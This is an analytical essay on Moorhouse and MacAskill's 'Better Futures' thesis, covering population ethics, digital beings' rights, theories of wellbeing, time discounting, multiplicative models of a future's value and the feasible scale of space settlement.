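Williams argues that a moral catastrophe would be likely even if all his readers' favourite political causes triumphed, a scenario close to the common-sense utopia. But Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" for any large loss of value, regardless of who is responsible or whether anyone acts wrongly. A society that stays small because nobody wants more children wrongs no one, yet on some views it loses nearly everything it could have achieved. Williams's probabilities are about wrongdoing, so they don't show how likely such a loss is.

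### The present world from several points of view

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on most moral views, the present world is a catastrophe in their sense of the word. Cosmopolitans, who give people everywhere equal weight, see millions of children dying each year from easily preventable diseases. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. On many religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. Environmentalists see ecosystems disappearing, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

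They claim that if any one of these views is right, much of the world's potential is wasted, not that the world is worse than extinction or getting worse.

An optimist about abundance can accept all of this. She might compare the world to a person whose life is good in every way except for severe chronic pain. That life could be far below its potential, yet a single cure could make it nearly ideal. Wealth and technology might likewise end poverty and factory farming, and in the common-sense utopia both are already gone. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for mistakes that people could make even when they are rich, free and satisfied.

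### Population size and length of life

Suppose a society can use its resources to support either 10 billion lives with a wellbeing of 100 each, or 10 trillion lives with a wellbeing of 10 each. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, offers several ways to score the two options. In this made-up example, *N* is the number of lives, and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

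| Theory | Score of a population | 10 billion lives at 100 | 10 trillion lives at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Sum of wellbeing | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Critical-level view | Sum of wellbeing, minus 20 for each life | 0.8 trillion | −100 trillion |
| Variable-value view | Average wellbeing × *N*/(*N* + 10 billion) | 50 | 10 |

On the total view, a society that chooses the smaller population achieves 1% of the value it could have. On the critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, here 20, so the larger population is far worse than no population. On the variable-value view, extra lives matter less as the population grows, and the larger population is worth a fifth as much as the smaller one.

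All of these theories have strange implications. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to "impossibility theorems", which prove that no theory of population ethics can satisfy several seemingly obvious principles at once.

The length of lives raises a similar problem. Suppose a life of *t* years has a wellbeing of √*t*, so that later years add less than earlier ones. One life of 10,000 years then has a wellbeing of 100, while 10,000 lives of one year have a total of 10,000. On the total view, a society that chooses extreme longevity loses 99% of the possible value. On a critical-level view that subtracts 2 from the wellbeing of each life, however, the short lives add up to −10,000 and the long one is worth 98.

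People might create one-year lives by starting up a digital being for a single task and then shutting it down. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a critical level could express the idea that death is bad in itself. Every life ends in one death, so subtracting a fixed amount for each death has the same effect as subtracting it for each life.

### Too few rights for digital beings, or too many

If people own digital beings as they now own software, those beings may be much worse off than they could have been, even if none of them suffers. Some moral views imply further losses. If death is bad in itself, each time someone switches off a digital being, or alters it enough, that may count as another death. Owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if the being enjoys its work, and the inequality between owners and owned may be unjust.

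Giving digital beings full rights carries a different risk. If there were 10 million digital beings in a world of 10 billion people, and their number doubled every year, they would be in the majority after ten years. If each had a vote, they could soon control most of what society does. Anyone who thinks the worth of a future depends on specifically human values might regard this as the loss of almost everything.

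In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse calls this attitude a "humanity forever" view. He contrasts it with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps in both who lives there and what they value. Both camps want to avoid an obvious disaster with AI, but they may disagree deeply about what should come next. Rights without votes might look like a sensible compromise, but would still seem unjust to someone who thinks all persons are entitled to political equality.

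Even a society that could work out the right answer might not act on it. Its leaders might know what they owe digital beings and not care. They might find it convenient to believe that these minds are mere tools, and train AI advisers that agree with them. Or a majority might outvote the people who know better.

### Pleasure, desires or a list of goods

Philosophers have three main theories of wellbeing. *Hedonism* holds that only the quality of conscious experience matters. *Desire theories* hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. *Objective-list theories* hold that goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also improve a life, whether or not they bring pleasure.

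The choice among these theories of wellbeing rarely matters today, because health, money and education help people on all three, but it could matter enormously to a civilisation that can design minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Suppose the resources needed for one rich human life could run a thousand such machines, each just as happy as the human. A hedonist would say that a society of humans achieves a thousandth of the value it could, while someone with an objective list might say that a society of machines has lost almost everything of value.

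Desire theories face their own problem, because wanting something is different from wanting to feel that you have it. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a guide from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches happiness, gives the example of a climber who wants to reach the top of Everest. Merely believing that she had reached it would not fulfil her desire, so she would be missing something in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like.

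It is also unclear which desires count toward wellbeing. Derek Parfit imagined a cheap and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes terrible pain when an addict stops taking it. The addict has a powerful desire for the drug every day and can always fulfil it. If wellbeing were simply the sum of fulfilled desires, becoming addicted would improve your life. A society that designed minds could repeat this on a vast scale by creating beings that constantly crave something trivial and get it.

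A natural fix is to count only "global" desires, those about how one's life goes as a whole, since few people would want an addict's life. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that this global desire theory is indistinguishable from the life satisfaction theory popular with social scientists. On that theory, a life goes well if the person is satisfied with it overall. If he is right, a government that aims to maximise life satisfaction has taken a side in a philosophical dispute about well-being, perhaps without knowing it. Designers could still achieve high life satisfaction easily by making minds with very low standards.

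### Dividing up space

Humanity might capture nearly all the resources it will ever control during the first period of space settlement, so the rule for dividing them could matter a great deal. If whoever arrives first can claim them, most may go to the few people who are most willing and able to grab them. If everyone alive gets an equal share and trade is limited, many shares will go to people who have no use for them, waste them or use them to do harm.

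Suppose one owner in a hundred settles her share and the rest leave theirs untouched. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible will say society has wasted 99% of what it had. Some environmentalists would prefer most of the reachable universe to remain a nature preserve forever, and would regret the settled share. People who care mainly about suffering might also regret it, because settlers could take suffering with them.

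### Discounting the future

A society might also give value less weight simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. Even a modest discount rate can have drastic results.

Suppose every year from 2100 onwards would be worth 100 units, for a million years. A society that discounts by 2% a year counts each year at 98% of the one before. In 2100 it finds a way to gain 1 unit at once by giving up half a unit in every year from 2300 onwards. In its calculations, value in 2300 counts for only 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, of value in 2100. The total loss, discounted, is

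0.5 × 0.98²⁰⁰ ÷ 0.02 ≈ 0.44

The society accepts because the gain is 1 and the discounted loss is 0.44. Without discounting, it has given up about 500,000 units to gain one.

If the society had 198 opportunities like this, it would take them all. The year 2100 would be worth 298 instead of 100, and every year from 2300 onwards would be worth 1 instead of 100. The future would keep only about 1% of its undiscounted value, but the society would judge it to be about 2% better than before.

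Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example in which the losses begin in 2250. At a discount rate of exactly 2%, that is slightly too early for the example to work, because the discounted loss would be about 1.2 times the gain and the society would refuse.

The argument also works only if many such trades are available. One possible example is running computers now instead of waiting until the universe is cooler, when the same energy might support far more computation. Scientists disagree about whether waiting would help.

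### Other possible mistakes

Moorhouse and MacAskill say their list is far from complete, but it includes several more candidates:

- People might allow some suffering to continue for the sake of autonomy, when suffering matters much more than they think.
- A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural or disruptive, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.
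- The future might consist of copies of one excellent life, when variety is important.
- Some people might live short natural lives alongside others with very long enhanced ones, when inequality is bad in itself.
- People might mishandle more exotic questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, how to think about infinite value, or whether to cooperate with distant civilisations that they can predict but never contact.
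- The first generation able to do so might fix its unreflective values in place. Or a society might fear moral error so much that it becomes meddling and paranoid.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, argues that spreading suffering wildlife across the universe, ignoring the interests of digital beings or punishing wrongdoers excessively could make the future worse than nothing. If so, giving humanity more power might do harm.

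### Why the inhabitants might not notice

Many of these losses have no victims who could complain. If a society is a billionth of the size it could have been, the missing people don't exist, and those who do might not benefit from a larger population. People are also poor judges of scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite studies in which the amount people would pay for a charitable project barely depended on how much good it would do. A society that can engineer desires could also make its members and their children perfectly content with very little.

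Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw a comparison with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to improvements in their lives. Someone might think a certain job would make her life almost ideal, but once she gets it, her expectations rise and she sees plenty of room for improvement. The same might happen to people who reached the common-sense utopia, and happen again after the next improvement. If so, a nearly ideal future is further away than it now seems.

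The two authors warn that the comparison could mislead, because people on a treadmill at least know they want something more, while the inhabitants of a flawed utopia might want nothing more and not know what they were missing.

Another reason for caution is that an inhabitant of the utopia could see plenty of room for improvement and still rate her world as mostly great, meaning at least as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Getting used to a wonderful life gives her no obvious reason to change that rating, and it might even lead her to underrate her life.

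### Whether disagreement makes the target narrow

The catalogue makes it very plausible that any future will badly disappoint somebody, but it doesn't follow that the correct moral view is hard to satisfy. If there were ten equally likely futures, and ten people who each objected to a different one on moral grounds, every future would disappoint someone. But on each person's moral view, nine of the ten futures would still be mostly great.

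Moorhouse and MacAskill make a stronger claim, that on many issues no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views. Even this doesn't show that the average view is fussy by their 1% threshold, which would require more than 99% of futures to fall short of great on that view. If we give the views equal weight, the average share of futures that fall short on a view equals the average share of views on which a future falls short. So the average future would have to fall short on more than 99% of views. A single dispute with two or three sides comes nowhere near that, although many disputes together might, depending on how their losses combine.

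An easygoing liberal, who cares mainly that people can live as they choose, can also deny that most of these mistakes would lose much value. If people freely decide to have few children, she sees no great loss. She doesn't need to settle which theory of wellbeing is right, since hedonists can enter experience machines while everyone else climbs real mountains. She may not mind who owns distant galaxies as long as everyone nearby has enough.

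One reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary thought many disputes over resources would disappear because each mind could live in a simulated world of its own design. Simulating a mind's surroundings might take far less computing power than simulating the mind itself. Such worlds would satisfy many people, but not someone who wants a real wilderness to survive.

Two of the mistakes are harder for the liberal to dismiss. If digital beings have moral status and wishes of their own, treating them as property violates her own principle, and they might greatly outnumber everyone else. In the common-sense utopia such beings hardly suffer, but they may not be free. And a society that discounts the future could leave later generations with neither wealth nor freedom. In both cases her standard is easy to meet only if society applies it to everyone it should cover.

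Other liberals object to ranking futures in advance at all. *Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which supports philosophically minded technologists, draws on John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living": people differ in what makes them flourish, and they find out by trying different ways of life and arguing about the results. On this view, no theorist can calculate the best future beforehand, because the knowledge needed to judge it doesn't exist yet.

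This is a good reason to distrust anyone's blueprint, and MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. But it concerns how people should search for a good future, which could be very hard to find even if they search in the right way. Experiments in living also work best when those who lose out from a failure can speak up. Digital beings without rights may be unable to do so, and people who never come to exist certainly can't.

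Williams argues that we can't guard against each possible error separately, because there are opposite ways to go wrong on most issues. He recommends putting far more effort into moral and scientific progress, and keeping society rich and flexible enough to change course when it discovers a mistake. Legislators could, for instance, write laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

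## Value as a product of many factors

How much a society loses by making several moral mistakes depends on how the losses combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that they multiply. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of six issues, such as how it treats digital beings, and the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, which would suggest a good future, but the product is 0.021 because the score of 0.03 reduces the product of the other five by 97%.

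The two rules also imply different priorities for improvement. Raising the 0.03 to 0.06 doubles the product, while raising the 0.87 to 0.90 increases it by about 3%. Both changes raise the average by the same amount.

### Five random factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model makes value the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor is 1/2 on average, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the average value is

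½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ᴺ

With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03, although the average score on each factor is still 0.5.

Finding out how many futures do well takes a little more work. With two factors, the product is at most *m* if the first factor is at most *m*, which has probability *m*. If the first factor is some larger number *u*, the second must be at most *m*/*u*, and adding up these cases for every *u* between *m* and 1 contributes another *m* × ln(1/*m*). Tian (2025), in *An elementary approach to the probability distribution of the product*, proves the general pattern, in which each extra factor brings in the next term of the series for the exponential function. For five factors, writing *L* for ln(1/*m*), the chance that the value is at most *m* is

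*m* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24)

Half of all futures then score below 0.01, and three quarters score below 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future in this example, but their definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 here.

A mostly-great future must have at least half the value of the best one. If the best is 0.48, the threshold is 0.24. *L* is then 1.427 and the bracket comes to 4.103. Multiplying the bracket by 0.24 gives 0.985, the share of futures that fall short, so about 1.5% pass. If the best is 0.64, the threshold is 0.32, the share that falls short is 0.994, and about 0.6% pass. The rough limit for calling a view fussy was 1%, so the share that passes is above or below that limit depending on which value is used for the best future.

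The benchmark from here on is the 99.99th percentile. By that standard, the share of mostly-great futures is 50% for one factor, 16% for two, 4% for three and less than 0.1% for ten. MacAskill asks whether the future's value might be dichotomous, either above 90% of the best or below 1% of it. In the five-factor model, 43% of futures fall below 1% and hardly any rise above 90%, so more than half lie in between.

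### Changing the assumptions

These results are very sensitive to what goes into the model. In each version below, the average future is measured against the best feasible future for that version:

| How the five factors combine | Average future | Mostly great | Eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of independent factors from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Product of independent factors from 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 95% | 0.5% |
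| Product of five factors that are always equal | 0.17 | 13% | 2% |
| Fifth root of the product | 0.44 | 35% | 0.3% |
| Average of the factors | 0.55 | 62% | 0.4% |

Narrowing the range of values each factor can take changes the result the most. If no single issue can reduce a future's value by more than a fifth, well over nine futures in ten are mostly great, even though the factors still multiply. So someone who thinks a rich and free society would avoid gross errors can accept that the factors multiply and still reject the pessimism. The model can't be used to check whether she is right, because the range is an input.

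Correlation between the factors also raises the average product. A society that reasons well about one issue will probably reason well about others. If all five factors are always equal, the average product rises from 1/32 to 1/6 without any improvement in the average factor. MacAskill draws the uncomfortable inference that a single decision-maker who might get everything right could be better than many who are nearly certain to get some things right and others wrong, even if the single one does somewhat worse on each issue. He adds that centralised power has a terrible record and that people should handle the argument with care.

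Factors can also trade off against each other. Suppose more autonomy always means less protection from suffering, so the two scores are *U* and 1 − *U*. Their product averages 1/6, compared with 1/4 for two independent factors. But the trade-off also lowers the maximum from 1 to 1/4, and 71% of futures reach at least half of that lower maximum.

I find the fifth root the most revealing change because it leaves the ranking of futures unchanged. A future that scores zero on any factor is still worth zero, yet more than fifty times as many futures are mostly great as under the plain product. Halving every score cuts the product to 1/32 but its fifth root only to 1/2. We can use the gamble that defines value to choose between the two measures. If a future that scores 0.5 on every factor is worth 1/32, it is only as good as a 3% chance of a future with perfect scores, with extinction otherwise.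 Many people who think one missing ingredient would ruin a future would be reluctant to accept that.

One good might also partly make up for the lack of another. If value is half the average of two factors plus half their product, a future with one perfect score and one zero is worth a quarter instead of nothing. In that case 27% of futures are mostly great, compared with 16% under pure multiplication and 51% under pure addition.

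Eutopias are rare in all five versions in the table, where at most 2% of futures come within 10% of the value of the luckiest one in ten thousand. Their rarity matters much less if the average future has more than half of that value.

Another weak point is that the estimate depends on how finely the factors are divided. Forethought's newsletter lists thirteen areas in which society could go wrong, and thirteen factors would bring the average value down to 1/8,192. Splitting "attitudes to wellbeing" into two entries would halve that figure without changing anything about the future. For the average to stay the same, the two new factors would have to be closer to 1 than the old one was.

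*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. That would be true if a near-best future had a perfect score, but the value of the best feasible future also falls as factors are added. With 200 factors, the average value is about 10⁻⁶⁰, while the "best feasible" future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. The model is no longer useful at that point, because the average exceeds the "best feasible" value. Nearly all of the average comes from futures too rare to affect the 99.99th percentile.

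The same review objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction. Allowing negative scores doesn't fix this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A future that scored −0.5 on both wellbeing and justice would be worth +0.25.

The model illustrates the conclusion but does not establish it, because anyone who multiplies several independent factors, each as likely to be near 0 as near 1, has already assumed most of the fragility in the result. The model therefore needs separate support, and Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two analogies.

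### Incomes and personal wellbeing

They write that individual wealth is roughly lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Wealth being the product of many factors would explain this, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. On their account, people who do well on every factor behind wealth, including luck, end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most of them.

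However, the paper they cite, *Pareto's Law of Income Distribution* by Clementi and Gallegati, is about income. Clementi and Gallegati use household surveys from the United States, Britain and Germany. They find that a lognormal curve fits the incomes of the bottom 97% to 99% of people, while those of the top 1% to 3% follow a power law, which has many more extreme values. They think different mechanisms are at work in the two groups, and that returns on assets probably explain the top incomes.

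For wealth, Wagner (2025) reports in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* that an exponential curve often fits the middle of the range better, with a power law at the top. A common explanation is that most people build wealth by adding up wages, whereas the rich earn returns on what they already own. *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026) describes the same two-part pattern and calls the exponential part strikingly stable across countries.

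The evidence that wealth is produced by factors multiplying together is mixed for most people. It is strongest for the rich, but their wealth multiplies because one fortune compounds year after year, which is different from separate qualities such as talent, health and luck multiplying together. Money also isn't the same as value. If every doubling of income improves a life by the same amount, wellbeing depends on the logarithm of income, so the effects of factors that multiply to produce income add up when measured in wellbeing.

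Wellbeing is the closer analogy. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone whose life goes well in every way except that she has chronic pain, severe depression or anxiety. They suggest her wellbeing might be much closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but adding the factors together can explain it too. If love, work, friendship and money each add 10 points and severe pain subtracts 25, her total drops from 40 to 15.

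A better test is whether good things are worth less to a person in severe pain. If wellbeing is a product, a new friendship does little for her, because it raises a small total by some percentage, whereas if wellbeing is a sum, the friendship helps her as much as it would help anyone. Depression may well act as a multiplier, since it can dull the enjoyment of everything else, but it is less clear that pain does.

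*The structure of psychological life satisfaction* notes that researchers typically treat overall life satisfaction as a simple sum of satisfaction with different parts of life, though a few studies argue that some parts have a disproportionate influence. Treating satisfaction as a sum is more a convention than a finding, so it is only weak evidence against Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that value is a product of many factors.

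It is also hard to find people with exactly one problem. *Understanding the relationship between life priorities and life satisfaction* reports a survey of people with mental disorders. Their average satisfaction was at or below the middle of the scale for mental health, physical health and work, but above it for every other part of life. Trouble with mental health thus tended to come with trouble in physical health and work. When such a person's overall wellbeing is low, we can't easily tell how much any one problem lowered it by itself.

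### Which moral views multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill give total utilitarianism as an example of a view on which value is a product of factors. Total wellbeing equals the number of lives times their average wellbeing, so even an enormous future is worth almost nothing if it contains the wrong kind of beings.

But the same view is also linear, meaning that the most value that can be achieved grows in proportion to the resources available. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on linear views, each large enough parcel of resources adds its value to the total independently. Happy beings in one galaxy, for example, are worth no less if the next galaxy is wasted. A mistake therefore ruins the whole only if people make it nearly everywhere.

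Suppose that 10,000 regions of space each draw their own five factors. Each region's expected value is still 1/32 of its maximum, but high and low results average out across regions, so the total is almost always close to 1/32 of its maximum too. Even the 99.99th percentile is only about 0.033. A typical future then has about 94% of the value of the best feasible one and counts as a eutopia, even though it falls 97% short of what perfect choices would have achieved. The toy model therefore fits decisions that a whole civilisation makes once much better than decisions that thousands of societies make separately.

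On other views, a future's value may be the product of factors such as happiness and diversity. If so, a future in which happy and free clones all live the same life is nearly worthless, and so is one in which the inhabitants are very diverse but feel no joy.

A hedonist doesn't count diversity as a factor, so she disagrees about the clones, but she sees no value in the joyless beings. Someone who believes in a list of objective goods can add them up, so joyless beings with knowledge and friendships still have something of value. She would multiply only if she thought knowledge and friendship were worthless to anyone who took no joy in them. An easygoing liberal cares mainly about whether the inhabitants are living as they wish, and might accept both futures.

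I suspect many people would call the joyless future worthless but the future of clones merely disappointing. The formula happiness × (½ + ½ × diversity) fits this view, because happiness is essential but losing all diversity removes only half the value. If both scores are random and independent, 31% of futures are mostly great, about twice as many as when both goods are essential.

On views like this, the share of futures that are mostly great depends heavily on how many goods are essential. If the three qualities Yudkowsky considers most important (sympathy, boredom and consciousness) were each an independent factor between 0 and 1, about 4% of futures would be mostly great. It takes five such factors to bring the share below 1%.

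## How much more a large future could hold

A society could avoid every mistake discussed so far and still, on some views, miss nearly all the value it could have achieved by staying small. The common-sense utopia keeps mostly to one solar system. How much value it misses depends on how much of the universe people or their machines could ever use, and on whether using twice as much would be twice as good.

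### How far travellers from Earth could get

Because the universe's expansion is speeding up, nothing sent from Earth today, even at the speed of light, will ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the part we can still reach the affectable universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that it contains 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars.

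Figures in *A Map of the Universe* allow a rough check. A light signal sent now can get about a third of the way to the edge of the observable universe, so about 3.6% of the volume is within reach. The observable universe contains about 170 billion bright galaxies and 6 × 10²² stars, which puts about 6 billion bright galaxies and 2 × 10²¹ stars within that volume. The galaxy count is lower than 20 billion at least partly because it leaves out faint galaxies, but the star count is also a fifth of Moorhouse and MacAskill's. A fivefold error hardly matters to an argument about factors of billions.

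The affectable universe is also shrinking, though slowly. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that it shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or about four galaxies out of 20 billion. He does not think this is a reason for a desperate rush.

### Six hours of sunlight

Being reachable by light doesn't make a galaxy reachable by a spacecraft. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to show that the remaining obstacles are small. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and to automate any task that anyone can perform. Their plan has five steps:

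1. *Build a replicator*, a machine that copies itself from raw materials. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet it builds a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 30 grams, including the machine's artificial intelligence.
2. *Give it brakes.* A launcher at home can supply the speed, but the probe must carry a rocket to slow down at the other end. This is why a 30-gram payload can need a 15-tonne probe.
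3. *Send spares.* At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram is like being next to an exploding grenade. They send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, and two at lower speeds.
4. *Take Mercury apart.* A square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mining. The mined material becomes solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, which power more mining. Because growth is exponential, the whole planet is gone in 31 years.
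5. *Launch the probes* with the collected energy. Each one that arrives builds collectors of its own and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

The title refers to the time needed to collect enough energy to launch probes with fusion rockets. Sending two to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. If the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into usable energy and the launcher wastes half of that, collecting enough energy takes six hours.

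| Speed (share of light speed) | Rocket | Mass at launch | Bright galaxies reached | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The resources needed are trivial in every row, even if the replicator weighs 500 tonnes and the launch takes thousands of years. Speed matters much more, since fission rockets reach only 3% as many galaxies as antimatter ones.

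Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise the requirement for the furthest galaxies from about 30 probes to about 700 trillion. They say this would make travel beyond our local group of galaxies a problem. By their formula, though, the slower probes would need at most about a thousand copies each, so thicker dust might shrink the reachable region without eliminating it.

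### How many lives the stars could support

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, and took it to have about 10¹³ stars. He noted that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that no other civilisation will get there first.

His cautious estimate is that the supercluster can hold 10²³ biological humans at a time, if an average star can support 10 billion of them, about as many as Earth might. This doesn't depend on digital minds, but it assumes that people can make living space around stars that have no planet like Earth.

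His other estimate is for minds that run on computers. He assumes that a star could supply 10⁴² operations per second and that 10¹⁷ are enough to simulate a human brain. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. The 10⁴² figure rests on designs for planet-sized computers that nobody has built. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing power than he assumed, the total falls to 10³⁵. If a simulated brain has no experiences, the number of lives may be zero.

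Extending both estimates to 10²² stars gives 10³² biological people or 10⁴⁷ digital ones. The common-sense utopia has 10¹¹ people. If all these lives were equally good and both societies lasted equally long, the utopia would contain 10⁻²¹ times as much wellbeing as the biological version. *Better Futures* gives the utopia a much higher value, 0.0001, on a view without limits.

### Why twice the space might be twice as good

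The size of a future matters morally only if more good lives make it better. On linear views such as total utilitarianism, they do, and doubling the resources doubles the achievable value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views *separable*, because each large region counts on its own. Suppose there are *n* similar galaxies and the best use of any one of them is worth *m*. The most value that all of them can hold is *n* × *m*, and an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves *m*. Its share is

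*m* ÷ (*n* × *m*) = 1/*n*

With 20 billion galaxies, one ideal galaxy would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Getting that one galaxy for certain would be only as good as a one-in-20-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. A mostly-great future would need about 10 billion galaxies, all put to ideal use.

The value *m* cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on whether a star supports 10 billion people or 10²⁵ digital minds. The result does assume that the best feasible future is close to perfect. If even the best one in ten thousand futures achieves only 1% of the value that perfect use of every galaxy would, an ideal Milky Way is worth one part in 200 million of that future's value.

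If value is separable, a person's joy is no less valuable because strangers elsewhere are also joyful. Practical effects can still depend on what exists elsewhere. For example, a new factory may be worth less if the neighbours already have ten, because its products are less useful. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that such effects even out at very large scales. Anyone who denies separability may have to say that the value of founding a happy city here depends on how many happy cities exist in galaxies we will never contact.

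A linear view also has to give value equal weight whenever it occurs, since the furthest galaxies take billions of years to reach. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, defend this with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred. It seems clear that we should save the two. Even a discount of one part in a million per year would shrink the value of galaxies reached a billion years from now by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴.

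Bostrom points out that a view can give size enormous weight even if it is only partly linear. Someone might care about total wellbeing and also about diversity, which may increase only slowly as the population grows. If the part of her view that concerns wellbeing is linear and significant, it will dominate in a large enough universe. This argument doesn't apply to views that limit how much total value there can be.

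### Whether anyone would go, and last long enough

Settling the galaxy may be feasible but not worthwhile. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) makes this argument about aliens. Settlers need a motive strong enough to justify the resources and risks, and even a civilisation whose star is dying needs to move only once. But Armstrong and Sandberg argue that one determined group within a civilisation is enough, such as utilitarians, space enthusiasts, a religious group or people fleeing oppression.

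The definition of the best feasible future strengthens their reply. If one future in a thousand contains a group that settles other galaxies and uses them well, such futures are common enough to set the benchmark. Doubts about motive therefore matter less than doubts about physics, because if probes can't survive the journey, no future will contain such a group. Engineering could also be an obstacle. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of the search for alien intelligence, describes work by Fow on failures that might stop self-replicating probes from ever filling a galaxy.

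The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, attacks the arithmetic. One estimate he discusses puts the number of future lives in the Milky Way at 10³⁶, from 10²⁵ lives per century for 10¹¹ centuries. That ignores the risk of extinction along the way. If the risk is 20% in every century, close to what some researchers think we face in this one, the expected number of further centuries is

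0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

so the expected number of lives falls to 4 × 10²⁵. At a risk of 0.1% per century it is still only about 10²⁸.

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value, so he works with averages. The best feasible future is near the top of the range, but a persistent extinction risk would limit it too. With a constant risk of 20% per century, only one future in ten thousand lasts longer than about 4,100 years. With a risk of 0.1%, one in ten thousand lasts longer than about 920,000 years. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so at either level of risk the best feasible future would be confined to our own galaxy and its closest companions, and an ideal Milky Way might be almost as valuable. For one future in ten thousand to last a billion years, the risk has to be below one in a million per century.

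The obvious answer is that the risk won't stay constant. No single war or plague can destroy settlements in thousands of galaxies, and if the danger mostly ends once the probes have left, humanity has to survive only until then. A 20% risk in each of ten centuries would leave about an 11% chance of survival, far more than one in ten thousand. In reply to similar arguments, Thorstad says that it is a striking claim that risk will soon fall to a permanently low level, and that there are reasons to doubt it. The case for size depends on this claim more than one would guess from the figure of 20 billion.

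He also objects that people rarely fill the space available to them. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. He cites projections by Geruso and Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the worldwide rate settles at 1.66 births per woman. Estimates based on how many people Earth can support reach 5 × 10¹⁶.

Settlement might be slow even if the settlers are eager. In Christian Tarsney's model, it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad supposes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone leaves for the next star, five light-years away, which cuts the speed to 0.5% of light speed. Crossing the Milky Way would then take about 20 million years. This is a serious delay if every century brings a risk of extinction, but otherwise it is short compared with the billions of years available. Armstrong and Sandberg's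 probes avoid most of this delay because they fly directly to their targets.

The point about birth rates doesn't support an easygoing view, because if most futures are small and a few are vast, the typical future falls even further short of the best on a linear view. Thorstad adds that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. So the largest futures, which are best on a linear view, may contain few humans.

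### Whether somebody else would fill the space

Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. If other civilisations would use half of them ideally whatever we did, only 10 billion galaxies would be at stake, and an ideal Milky Way would be worth one part in 10 billion. That fraction becomes large only if others would take almost all of the galaxies, or would use them almost as well as our best descendants could.

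Nobody has seen any sign of such civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched five billion years ago from up to 388 million galaxies could have reached us by now, which makes the lack of signs more puzzling. One explanation is that we are alone or early, in which case, they note, our future could be far bigger than people commonly think. But the lack of signs is weak evidence about the fastest-expanding civilisations, because their probes would arrive soon after the first light that could reveal them.

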